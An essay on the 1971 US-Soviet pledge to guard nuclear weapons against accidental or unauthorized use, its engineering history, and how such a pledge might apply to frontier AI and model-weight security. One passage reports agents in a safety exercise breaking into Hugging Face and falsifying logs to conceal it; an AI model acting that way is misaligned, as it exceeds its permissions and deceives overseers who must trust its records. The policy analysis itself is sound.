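# Pledges of Internal Safeguards: From the 1971 Nuclear Accidents Agreement to Frontier AI

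## The 1971 pledge and what it asks of each side

On 30 September 1971, in Washington, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war. In its first article, each government promised to maintain and improve its own protections against the accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons. Both governments feared a war that neither had chosen. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which includes the text and a short official history, lists four possible triggers: a technical malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident, and an unauthorized action.

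The agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), where the two countries were negotiating limits on their long-range missiles and missile defenses. Alongside the main talks, the delegations set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the direct line between Washington and Moscow. By the State Department's account, both groups dealt with communication, not with how a government guards its own weapons. By August the Americans were ready to finish this part without waiting for the rest of SALT. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a secret memorandum, records that President Nixon authorized the head of his delegation to tell the Soviets that the United States was prepared to conclude an executive agreement, which needs no Senate vote. The delegation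 head could initial the text once Washington had approved it. Nixon wanted allies and Congress consulted before anyone signed, and he kept the final decision on the timing and procedure of signature for himself.

Most of the other articles cover communication between the two sides. Each side must notify the other at once of an accident or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could lead to war. It must also report at once any unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens or interference with those systems. Each side must announce in advance any missile launch that will leave its territory in the other's direction, and use the hotline for urgent matters.

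### Article 1, phrase by phrase

In Article 1, a single sentence, each party "undertakes to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary" the "existing organizational and technical arrangements" by which it guards against "accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons under its control". This obligation is real but small, and most of the article's phrases narrow it further.

The word "undertakes" in Article 1 creates a legal obligation, so a government that signed it cannot later describe it as an aspiration. The drafters chose weaker wording elsewhere. Under Article 5, a party "may" inform the other side, or ask it for information, after an unexplained nuclear incident. Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration, and none of the nine articles provides for withdrawal.

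The words "to maintain and to improve" set two duties. Each party must keep its safeguards from decaying, which means replacing worn locks, continuing to train crews, and keeping up the checks on who may handle a weapon when budgets shrink. Each must also improve its safeguards over time, but the drafters set no rate or goal, so a party that made one modest change in a decade could claim to have done so.

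The phrase "as it deems necessary" lets each party judge for itself what the pledge requires, but the extent of that discretion depends on which verb the phrase modifies. If it modifies only "improve", the duty to maintain is unconditional, and a party that scrapped a lock without replacing it would be in breach whatever it thought of the lock. If it modifies both "maintain" and "improve", a party could drop any safeguard it had come to think unnecessary. The commas allow either reading. The official American summary, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, follows the second, describing a pledge to take the measures that "each considers necessary to maintain and improve" its safeguards. The Russian text has equal authority, so nobody could settle the question from the English punctuation alone.

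Even on the broad reading, a government that concluded its safeguards were inadequate and then did nothing would break its pledge. But that breach would depend on what officials privately believed, which the other side cannot observe.

The word "existing" sets the baseline at whatever arrangements each side had in September 1971. The agreement does not describe those arrangements, and neither government had to describe them, so each side promised to maintain safeguards that the other may never have seen. Two sides with very unequal safeguards could also both comply in full, because the weaker one would only have to keep what it had and add whatever it thought necessary.

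The phrase "organizational and technical arrangements" covers people and rules as well as devices. A permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code, is a technical arrangement, and the two-person rule, under which no one may be alone with a weapon, is an organizational one. The drafters wrote "and", so neither side could leave the subject to engineers alone, but they did not require any particular device or rule. That omission was probably as much a convenience as a weakness, because a list of required measures would have gone out of date, and each side would have learned something from it about how the other's safeguards worked.

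The verb "guard" makes the pledge a duty of effort, so an accident would not by itself prove a breach. A party could also breach the pledge without having an accident, because a poorly protected weapon can sit in a bunker for years without incident.

The phrase "under its control" limits the pledge to weapons that a party controls, wherever they are. It covers an American bomb in an allied country for as long as American forces control it, but not the weapons of Britain, France or China. A stolen weapon is no longer under the party's control, but the guards who failed to protect it were, so the sensible reading is that Article 1 applies until the weapon is lost. After that, if the incident could involve a detonation and a risk of war, Article 2 requires the party that lost the weapon to give notice and make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it.

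The agreement sets no standard for the safeguards, such as a maximum tolerable chance of an accidental detonation. The parties do not have to report their arrangements or any changes to them. There are no inspections, and there is no penalty for falling short. Article 7 provides for consultations on how the agreement is working, but only "as mutually agreed", so either government could decline to discuss the other's concerns. The closest thing to a reporting requirement is the duty to announce an accident, since the announcement would reveal that some safeguard had failed. But this duty covers only incidents that could lead to war. If a bomb burned in its hangar and nobody could have mistaken the fire for an attack, the owner would not have to disclose it.

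### A mutual promise, kept separately

Both governments made the pledge at the same moment and in the same words, but the safeguards are unilateral: each side acts alone, on its own weapons and within its own forces. Article 1 requires no contact between them, so American engineers could do everything it requires without learning anything about Soviet weapons, and Soviet engineers could do the same. Launch notification works differently, because a party keeps that promise by sending the other a message, and a government that detects a launch in its direction knows whether it received one.

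The US government preferred to keep the two countries' systems separate. In May 1970 the American delegation, acting on instructions, revised a draft statement on accidental and unauthorized launch so that nobody would read it as an offer of joint systems.

The two governments continued to develop the agreement in later years, most visibly its provisions on messages. In 1985 they signed a "common understanding" relating to it during a session of the commission that reviewed their arms treaties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*. In 1987 they agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, permanent offices for exchanging notices, and a protocol in United Nations records routes Article 4's launch notifications through them. An office can handle launch notices because each has a sender, a recipient and a date, but Article 1 produces no messages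 for it to handle.

### Accidents, unauthorized acts and safeguards

Accidental use is a harmful event that nobody intended, as when a bomber crashes and the heat from its burning fuel sets off the bomb on board. Unauthorized use is deliberate but lacks permission from the proper authority, for example when an officer launches a missile without an order. The two call for different protection, because a casing that survives a fire would not stop an officer who has the codes.

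Neither an accident nor an unauthorized act is yet a war. According to a 1960 essay in Air & Space Forces Magazine, an accident can lead to war only by triggering a decision, so governments must constrain the decisions that follow accidents as well as prevent the accidents themselves. The 1971 agreement fits this division well. Article 1 addresses the accident or unauthorized act itself. The notification articles are meant to help the leader on the other side, who has minutes to judge what a flash or a radar echo means and will judge better with an explanation.

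The safeguards of the 1971 pledge are the locks, rules and training with which a state protects its own arsenal, and no outsider needs to see them. The drafters wrote "arrangements" in Article 1, but the official American summary uses "safeguards", as do most people who discuss the subject. The word can mislead because the International Atomic Energy Agency also uses it for the inspections and accounting of nuclear material by which it checks, from outside, that states are not diverting material from civilian programs into bombs.

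### Carrying the pledge over to AI

Could states make a like pledge about AI, and could anyone tell whether they were keeping it?

A pledge on frontier AI would cover different things from the 1971 pledge. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its developer is the organization that trains it. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) points out that most developers are private companies or other bodies outside government. This makes the phrase "under its control" harder to apply to a state. Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, given enough computing power. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights for anyone to download, and no safeguard can recall them afterwards. An AI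 agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools such as code, browsers or other software.

Accidental and unauthorized use of nuclear weapons both have counterparts in AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives an example of an accident in which an unintended AI-driven cyberattack shuts down a hospital. Unauthorized use includes a thief running a model from stolen weights or an employee getting around the developer's access rules.

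VOA also reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If nobody at OpenAI wanted this, it was an accident from the company's point of view, but it hardly resembles a short circuit, since the agents took a series of steps toward a goal and then tried to conceal them. The case has no nuclear parallel, because a bomb never chooses a target. An AI agent may be both the thing being guarded and the one that acts, so for AI the term "unauthorized use" has to include action by a system without permission from the people responsible for it.

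Proposals that apply Cold War precedents to AI have mostly focused on communication. In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) cites the 1971 agreement and suggests that Washington and Beijing sign an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement" modeled on it. He adapts two of its provisions. The duty to report nuclear accidents over the hotline becomes a channel for AI incidents, and the advance notice of missile launches becomes advance notice of major training runs or new AI-enabled military systems. He does not use Article 1. He considers prevention the rightful focus of many other measures, but his subject is what to do once it has failed. He favors a hotline partly because the two governments could set one up without first addressing disputes such as the export controls on advanced chips.

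Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reaches the same conclusion from nuclear, cyber and public-health precedents. It proposes a voluntary channel that would carry technical facts and impose no enforceable commitments. The channel would cover only discrete events, not a model's slow degradation. In a qualifying event, an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behavior would endanger life or property and demand an urgent, large-scale response.

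The two governments have since moved in this direction. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, they agreed, by the American account, on a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and compares them with the hotline of 1963 and the 1972 agreement on incidents between warships at sea. The Chinese account of the meeting included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control". This is closer to the subject of Article 1 than a hotline is, but it lacks the verb "undertakes" and, as worded, commits neither government to any particular work at home.

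Even a notification channel depends on such work, because a government cannot pass on news of a break-in that a company has kept secret. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

Some proposals do govern each side's own conduct. The most demanding resemble arms control far more than Article 1. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes capping the computation used to train a model and verifying the cap by tracking AI chips and their use. It also concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

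Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed more modest measures in September 2026, as described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide independently on the use of nuclear weapons. Like Article 1, both proposals would bind each side in how it runs its own systems, but they restrict what AI may do and barely address who must maintain the safeguards. Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy. The parties to Article 1 could diverge in the same way without breaking it, since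 each kept the right to decide what was necessary.

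## How nuclear weapons are guarded and where the guards failed

Article 1 left each government to choose its own safeguards, and any government doing so faces two conflicting requirements. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines the goal as a weapon that always detonates on its target when the President has authorized it and never detonates otherwise. Engineers call this the always/never problem.

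Most measures that help prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations make weapons less likely to work when ordered, and vice versa. A government concerned only with prevention could keep its weapons in pieces, while one concerned only with readiness could hand live weapons to every crew. A switch that blocks a stray firing signal can also stick when the signal is real. In the late 1950s Sandia, the laboratory that designs the electrical and mechanical parts of American warheads, wanted to add motion-sensing switches to missile warheads. The Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable, according to *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, a Sandia engineer.

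By 1984 a Pentagon directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". In practice, military requirements limited how safe the weapons could be. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the House Armed Services Committee report that quotes the directive, came from a panel of physicists under Sidney Drell of Stanford that reviewed the arsenal for Congress.

### Building a weapon that survives a crash

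Early American bomber crews carried a bomb's nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target. Until they did, a crash could set off only the chemical explosive. According to Elliott's *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (2005), this practice ended in 1957, when manufacturers began to seal the nuclear material inside the bomb. Sealed weapons could be readied faster and were safer to handle. But they always contained the nuclear material, so designers had to find other ways to prevent accidental nuclear explosions.

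One-point safety is the most basic safeguard. In a nuclear weapon, a shell of chemical explosive surrounds the nuclear core, or pit, and compresses it from all sides at once when the weapon is used as intended. A crash or fire would probably set off the explosive at a single point, so designers make the weapon so that such a lopsided explosion produces practically no nuclear yield. The chemical explosion can still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium.

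An environmental sensing device keeps a weapon from arming until it detects the conditions of a real delivery. A missile warhead, for example, should undergo hard acceleration and then free fall, so designers fit accelerometers or barometers that close a switch only under those conditions. This works well for a weapon in a bunker or on a burning runway, but much less well when an aircraft breaks up in flight, because a bomb that falls out of the wreckage moves much like one dropped on purpose.

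Until the late 1960s, engineers also relied on damage to disable weapons, assuming that a fire would melt a solder joint or ruin a circuit. A new safety group at Sandia tested such assumptions, and Weaver writes that the results shocked even the engineers. Burned circuit boards shorted in unexpected places, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The group filled a "burned board room" with the evidence and showed it to managers and visiting defense officials.

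Sandia developed enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS) from this work in 1972. ENDS encloses the parts that set off the weapon in a barrier against stray electricity. Electricity can pass through the barrier only at two strong links, which are rugged switches that stay open in an accident and close only on a specific signal. One link responds to a coded input that expresses a human decision to use the weapon, and the other responds to the flight path that the weapon should follow. The barrier also encloses a weak link, such as a capacitor, which the weapon needs in order to detonate and which fails permanently at a fairly low temperature.

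The weapon's safety depends on the order in which these parts fail. No barrier survives every fire, but if the weak link fails first, the weapon is already inoperable when the barrier and the strong links fail. This protection works without anyone noticing the fire or pressing a button, a large advantage over any safeguard that needs a person to act.

Two strong links also let engineers claim a level of safety that they could never demonstrate for one device. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported that tests and analysis supported a failure chance of less than 1 in 1,000 for a single link. At 1 in 1,000 each, two links that fail independently would both fail in one accident in a million. That figure depends on independence. If 1 accident in 100,000 involved a blow that opened both links at once, the total risk would be about 11 in a million, and a third link that gave way to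 the same blow would barely reduce it. Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as designs grow more complex.

Insensitive high explosive makes an accident less likely to scatter plutonium. Conventional high explosive can detonate when it strikes something at about 100 miles an hour, whereas the insensitive kind needs 1,200 or more. The panel estimated that detonating one warhead's explosive could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometers, compared with about one square kilometer for a fire without a detonation. But insensitive explosive holds only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it. Using it in the W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II missile would have meant accepting a lower yield, perhaps a tenth less range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. In 1983 planners chose conventional explosive because they judged that submarines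 and their bases were isolated enough for the added safety to matter little. In 1990 the panel urged the government to reexamine that judgment.

### One in a million, and what 32 accidents can prove

In 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the civilian agency that built the weapons, set numerical limits on the risk of accidental detonation. In normal storage and operation, the chance that a weapon detonates prematurely must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an abnormal environment such as a crash or fire, the limit is one in a million per exposure or accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives its arming signal. A separate standard, for one-point safety, limits the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT to one in a million. Weaver and the House panel both give these numbers, and Weaver adds that the weapons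 laboratories still follow essentially the same standards.

They were far stricter than an initial Pentagon study had recommended. That study assumed the public would put up with accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and it proposed a maximum chance of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. At 1 in 125 a year, the chance of at least one explosion over thirty years is about one in five.

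The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents and reports that none caused even a partial nuclear detonation. If every weapon had met Walske's limit of one in a million per accident, and each accident had exposed one weapon, the chance of any detonation across all 32 would have been about 1 in 31,000. With four weapons in each accident, as in some bomber crashes, it would have been about 1 in 7,800. If each weapon in normal storage has a one in a billion chance of ever going off, the chance that any would in an arsenal of 30,000, near the American peak in the 1960s, is about 1 in 33,000.

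The older weapons did not meet that standard, so those figures do not describe the risk in the actual accidents. ENDS entered the stockpile only in 1977, with a new version of the B61 bomb, after all but the last of the 32 listed accidents. Even if the earlier weapons had a 1 in 100 chance of detonating in each accident, the probability of no detonation in 32 accidents would have been about 72 percent.

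Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report for the chairman of a congressional committee, called the nuclear safety record perfect. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but that proves little. If the accidents are treated as comparable trials, the record rules out only a risk above about 9 percent per accident, at 95 percent confidence. The limit should be higher, because some of the early bombs had no capsule inside and could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Showing by experience alone that the risk is no more than one in a million would take about three million accidents without a detonation. The laboratories' confidence therefore rests on physics, on tests of parts, and on the assumption that the parts fail independently. The House panel considered it physically impossible to confirm such small risks for every contingency.

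The number of accidents is open to dispute. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* gives 33 officially confirmed accidents, and cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Eric Schlosser, who wrote a history of nuclear accidents, distrusts the government's figures. His interviewer, Drollette (2023), points out in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* that the official term "Broken Arrow" is vague because it has to cover fires, thefts and losses. If all 1,200 weapons had been in a real crash or fire, the one-in-a-million standard would have allowed a total risk of about 1 in 830. Most were presumably in milder incidents, but the count doesn't show how severe each incident was.

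### Locks, partners and custody

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as the measures that allow authorized use of a weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. It is separate from safety design, which deals with fires and crashes. Delay matters because a lock on a stolen weapon mainly gives the owner time to recover it.

The United States developed its locks because it worried about its allies. Around 1960, an inspection team found nuclear-armed aircraft at bases in Germany and Turkey ready for takeoff, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was a young sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked one sentry what he would do if a pilot took off without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist, told him to shoot the bomb.

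The permissive action link (PAL) was a better safeguard, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for weapons in Europe. In *The secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004), a computer scientist who has studied the public record on PALs, argues that they were meant mainly to keep American control over weapons that an ally or an advancing enemy might capture, rather than to guard against American launch officers. The Pentagon worried about anything that might block a launch, but it could see an advantage in PALs because locked weapons could be sent forward to exposed units in West Germany.

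Published accounts describe five categories:

| Category | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| A | One code of four digits | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads such as the Pershing's |
| B | One code of four digits | For bombs; a crew could work it from the cockpit, and later versions limited the number of tries |
| C | Six digits | Limited tries; perhaps only a later model of Category B |
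| D | Several codes of six digits | Commanders can unlock selected groups of weapons; limited tries |
| F | Twelve digits | Otherwise similar to Category D |

Limiting the number of tries makes a lock much harder to open by guessing. Suppose a lock accepts one four-digit code and shuts down after five wrong guesses. There are 10,000 possible codes, so a thief guessing at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening it. With six digits and the same limit, the chance falls to 1 in 200,000. Without a limit, a thief who made one guess every ten seconds could try every four-digit code in little more than a day and every six-digit code in under four months. Elliott notes that early mechanical combination locks had no limit.

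But the limit can also hurt the weapon's owner. On the later PALs, too many wrong codes disable the weapon until a factory rebuilds it, so a tired crew could disable its own bomb by mistyping. Some Category D devices accept any of six codes, which adds flexibility but gives five random guesses about a 1 in 33,000 chance of success, six times the chance with a single code. None of these odds apply if the people who set the code choose an obvious one.

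A permissive action link (PAL) sits inside the weapon. Separate coded systems control the vehicle that carries it, so a crew cannot launch a missile until it receives a code. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists PALs together with two safeguards that concern people, the two-person concept and a program for checking the reliability of personnel. The reliability checks continue after someone has the job, because that person may later develop drinking or money problems.

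The two-person rule relies on the same multiplication of probabilities as the two strong links. If one person in 10,000 with access to a weapon would misuse it when alone, then in only one randomly chosen pair out of 100 million would both people be willing to. This calculation assumes that the two act independently. They don't if one can threaten or persuade the other or, probably far more often, if the second has got used to approving whatever the first has done.

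Custody adds another barrier. In NATO countries, an American unit holds the weapons. Under the 1996 Department of Defense manual, it hands one to an allied unit only after valid orders arrive through both the NATO and American chains of command.

The United States took much longer to fit the locks than to invent them. In 1974, when two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many American tactical weapons had no PALs. It took two more years to fit one to every weapon that was supposed to have it. In 1981, almost twenty years after the first PALs and ten years after Washington had promised to improve its safeguards, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks.

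The always/never conflict remains even with a complete set of modern locks, because somebody has to release the codes. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) argues that after a first limited strike, a president who fears losing contact with the forces has reasons to authorize further strikes in advance, or even to send the one code that unlocks every missile. Crews could then fire again without a new presidential order. Revoking this permission would mean carrying new codes and equipment to each base, which often takes a full day, and to each submarine, which can take weeks. The paper concludes that no system can offer both wartime flexibility and complete protection against unauthorized launch.

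### Soviet and Chinese arrangements

Outsiders know much less about how the Soviet Union, the other party to the 1971 pledge, guarded its weapons. According to the usual account, a special directorate of the defense ministry kept the warheads, many of them in storage sites apart from the forces that would fire them, and launch crews needed codes from the General Staff in Moscow. In earlier years the secret police also helped guard the warheads. Some Western specialists have judged this system tighter than the American one, at least against a disloyal officer. American officials told Moscow about PALs in the 1960s, but it is unclear when Soviet engineers copied the idea, or how far.

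China seems to have gone even further to prevent unauthorized launches. For decades it kept most of its warheads in central storage, away from the missiles, and only the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, could release them. This made it harder for a crew to launch a nuclear weapon without permission, but it also made the weapons less certain to be usable when ordered, since an enemy might strike before the warheads reached their missiles. China has since built large fields of missile silos, as well as submarines that would have to carry complete weapons on patrol, so it probably no longer stores warheads separately across the whole force.

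Much of the information circulating about both countries comes from former officers, defectors and foreign intelligence estimates. Neither government has published anything like the American accident summaries. Several Soviet submarines are known to have sunk with nuclear weapons aboard, but accidents at storage sites or on the road could have stayed secret. Comparing accident totals would mostly measure how much each government has disclosed.

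### Where the safeguards failed

Most American nuclear weapons accidents in the 1950s and 1960s involved aircraft. In 1958 a bomber accidentally dropped an unarmed nuclear bomb on a family's garden in Mars Bluff, South Carolina, and the bomb's chemical explosive blew a crater 50 to 70 feet across, according to Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013).

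The crash near Goldsboro, North Carolina, came closer to catastrophe. On 24 January 1961 a B-52 broke apart in the air and its two hydrogen bombs fell free. One broke up on impact, and the other came down almost intact under its parachute. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of the second bomb's four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the case in 1969, wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a major disaster. He added that on other flights crews had found the same kind of switch in the armed position, because of a shorted wire or human error. Several of the bomb's safety mechanisms were designed to respond to motions that the fall itself produced, which makes Goldsboro the clearest example of safeguards failing together.

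In January 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over Palomares, Spain, and four bombs fell. The chemical explosive in two of them detonated on impact and spread plutonium around the farming village. Workers shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, and searchers took about eighty days to recover the last bomb from the sea. Two years later, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland, losing all four of its bombs. In a teaching text for the Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, Reese identifies these as the only two accidents that dispersed nuclear material widely.

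In both accidents one-point safety held and there was no nuclear yield. Elliott thinks insensitive explosive would have prevented most of the contamination. The quickest remedy came the day after the Thule crash, when the Air Force permanently ended the flights that had kept armed bombers in the air around the clock. The House panel knew of no accident since then that had dispersed plutonium from an American weapon.

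In September 1980, a repairman in a Titan II missile silo at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. It fell about seventy feet, bounced into the missile and opened a leak in a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the vapor exploded, killing one person and seriously injuring others. Recovery teams found the warhead intact. The warhead's protections worked, but those around the missile did not keep a dropped tool from causing an explosion. Unredacted credits the explosion with prompting the official list of 32 accidents.

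In August 2007, a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 with cruise missiles for transport to a base in Louisiana. The crew believed that all the missiles were unarmed, but six carried nuclear warheads. Several people should have checked the missiles in the storage bunker, on the trailer and at the aircraft. None of them found the warheads, and for about a day and a half nobody knew that they were missing from storage. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require. Nothing was damaged, and PALs and strong links would still have made a detonation very unlikely. Custody failed because each person trusted that an earlier one had checked.

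The case of the Minuteman missiles is harder to judge. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that for years the launch code on Minuteman missiles had been eight zeros. On this account, which Elliott repeats, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had locks installed in the 1960s, but Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, set the code to zeros so that the locks would never slow a launch. The locks were in place but not really used until 1977. Bellovin objected that Blair had confused a PAL, which locks the warhead, with a control on launching the missile. The length of the code supports Bellovin, since Elliott found no known category of PAL that takes eight digits. But Bellovin did not doubt the zeros, and thought them unsurprising given the Pentagon's fear of failing to launch. The Air Force later denied that such a code had ever enabled a Minuteman. The claim therefore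 rests mainly on one well-informed former officer, and the Air Force, which denies it, has an interest in the answer.

### Can organizations be made reliable?

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the American political scientist Scott Sagan used such episodes to test two schools of thought. One school had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run dangerous operations every day with very few disasters. Its members argued that an organization can be very reliable if its leaders put safety first and it builds in redundancy, trains people to act well without waiting for orders, and learns from mistakes. The other school followed the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and where trouble spreads faster than people can react.

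Sagan expected the optimists to explain the American nuclear record better, but he concluded the opposite. In one of his cases, a safeguard against saboteurs nearly put nuclear weapons in the air. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer had to stop them on the runway.

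His account of Thule is even more troubling. Bombers circled there partly to watch over a missile-warning radar, so that commanders could find out whether the base still existed if they lost contact with the radar. If the burning aircraft had struck the radar and one of its bombs had partly detonated, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and a sensor would have reported a nuclear explosion. A Soviet surprise attack would have looked much the same. The Air Force's backup for the radar had therefore created a new way for both to fail at once.

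Sagan also noted that officers who report a near miss may harm their careers, and that a command that investigates itself tends to find that the system worked. Researchers of the optimistic school replied that they had only described how some organizations do unusually well, and had never claimed that any was infallible. Sagan's critics could also point out that none of the near misses he described ended in a nuclear detonation, which might mean that the layers of protection worked. The record is not enough to tell skill from luck, because a fairly dangerous system could easily have produced it, as the arithmetic of the 32 accidents shows.

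On the narrower question of redundancy, the evidence favors Sagan, but extra barriers did help when engineers had tested whether one event could defeat them all. They helped much less at Goldsboro, where a single fall defeated several barriers in a row, and at Minot, where the same habit of trust did.

### What drove improvement after 1971

Sandia's engineers had ENDS ready a year after the pledge, but getting it into weapons took most of two decades. In 1974 they questioned the safety of the bombs and missiles on aircraft kept ready for immediate takeoff. They were particularly worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile whose warhead lacked ENDS and might scatter plutonium, or conceivably do worse, if the aircraft caught fire. The missile stayed on alert bombers for another sixteen years.

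A presidential task force led by William Clark found in 1985 that the technical means for improving safety had existed since 1973 but that modification of weapons had begun only in 1984. It called the delay distressing. Three years later, a review led by Gordon Moe for the Energy Department warned that attention to safety had waned. The services preferred to spend money on new weapons rather than on replacing or rebuilding old ones, and the expense looked less urgent with each year that passed without a detonation. New three-dimensional computer models then indicated that an unintended nuclear detonation was more likely for some warheads than older two-dimensional models had implied.

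Publicity got the SRAM-A missile taken off alert aircraft after sixteen years of internal warnings had failed to do so. In May 1990 The Washington Post reported on the dangers. That same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990), the directors of all three weapons laboratories told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the missile should come off alert aircraft. Energy Department officials at the same hearing maintained that all the weapons were safe. Within weeks Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew the missile from the alert force.

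The Drell panel, reporting to the House Armed Services Committee that December, found that 52 percent of the stockpile had ENDS at the start of 1990 and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. It attributed part of the delay to how the government reviewed safety. The service that used a weapon chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most of their members answered to that service. The panel recommended independent "red teams", whose members had no part in designing the weapon and could take unresolved disputes to the two cabinet secretaries responsible. It also wanted a weapon's supporters to have to show that it was safe, rather than rely on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

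By 1995 the panel's concerns had mostly gone away. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* attributes this largely to the retirement of old weapons. The military gave up many of the worst designs because it no longer needed them after the Cold War, which is a less flattering explanation than better management.

None of these accounts credits the 1971 pledge. The Drell panel derives its standards from Walske's letters of 1968 and from departmental directives. Weaver explains the same history through accidents, tests and budgets, and does not mention the agreement. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001), an internal history by an engineer who led much of the safety work, lists Goldsboro, Palomares, Thule, the Walske letter, the 1974 warning and the Drell panel in its contents, but not the agreement.

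Engineers seldom cite treaties, so their not mentioning the agreement is weaker evidence against its influence than it seems. The pledge may have had some diplomatic value, or some effect inside the Soviet Union, for which no comparable history is available. In the United States, the timing suggests that it had little effect. The Walske standards, the end of the airborne alert and the tests behind ENDS all came before September 1971, and the slowest years for refitting old weapons came after. An engineer who wanted a dangerous missile taken off alert in 1974 could have cited Article 1, but the article set no deadline, and its wording allowed the Pentagon to refuse if it did not deem the change necessary.

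## Protecting model weights and limiting access to them

A government making a pledge like Article 1 about AI would have to decide which safeguards to maintain and improve. The most familiar ones protect a model from people who want to steal it or use it for something its developer forbids. Both kinds of protection depend on keeping control of the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission.

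*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research organization RAND, makes the case for guarding weights, and much of the later work builds on it. Weights are the result of training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that these models read and write. A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training but still needs computers to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

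Model weights are easier to protect than other AI secrets. They take up terabytes, and few people need to read them directly. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a policy report that drew on 21 experts, calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation. An architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to remember, and many engineers need to know it. Much training data comes from public websites.

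A pledge limited to weights would not cover the methods used to improve a model. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), these methods are held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and some can be passed on in a brief conversation. A rival that learned the methods could train a comparable model on its own chips.

### Why a stolen model is harder to contain than a stolen warhead

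A warhead is a single object, so its owner can discover a theft by counting the arsenal, and a permissive action link may keep the weapon locked while troops search for it. Someone who steals model weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so counting would not reveal the theft. The thief can then make more copies for the price of a disk, and recovering one does not remove the others.

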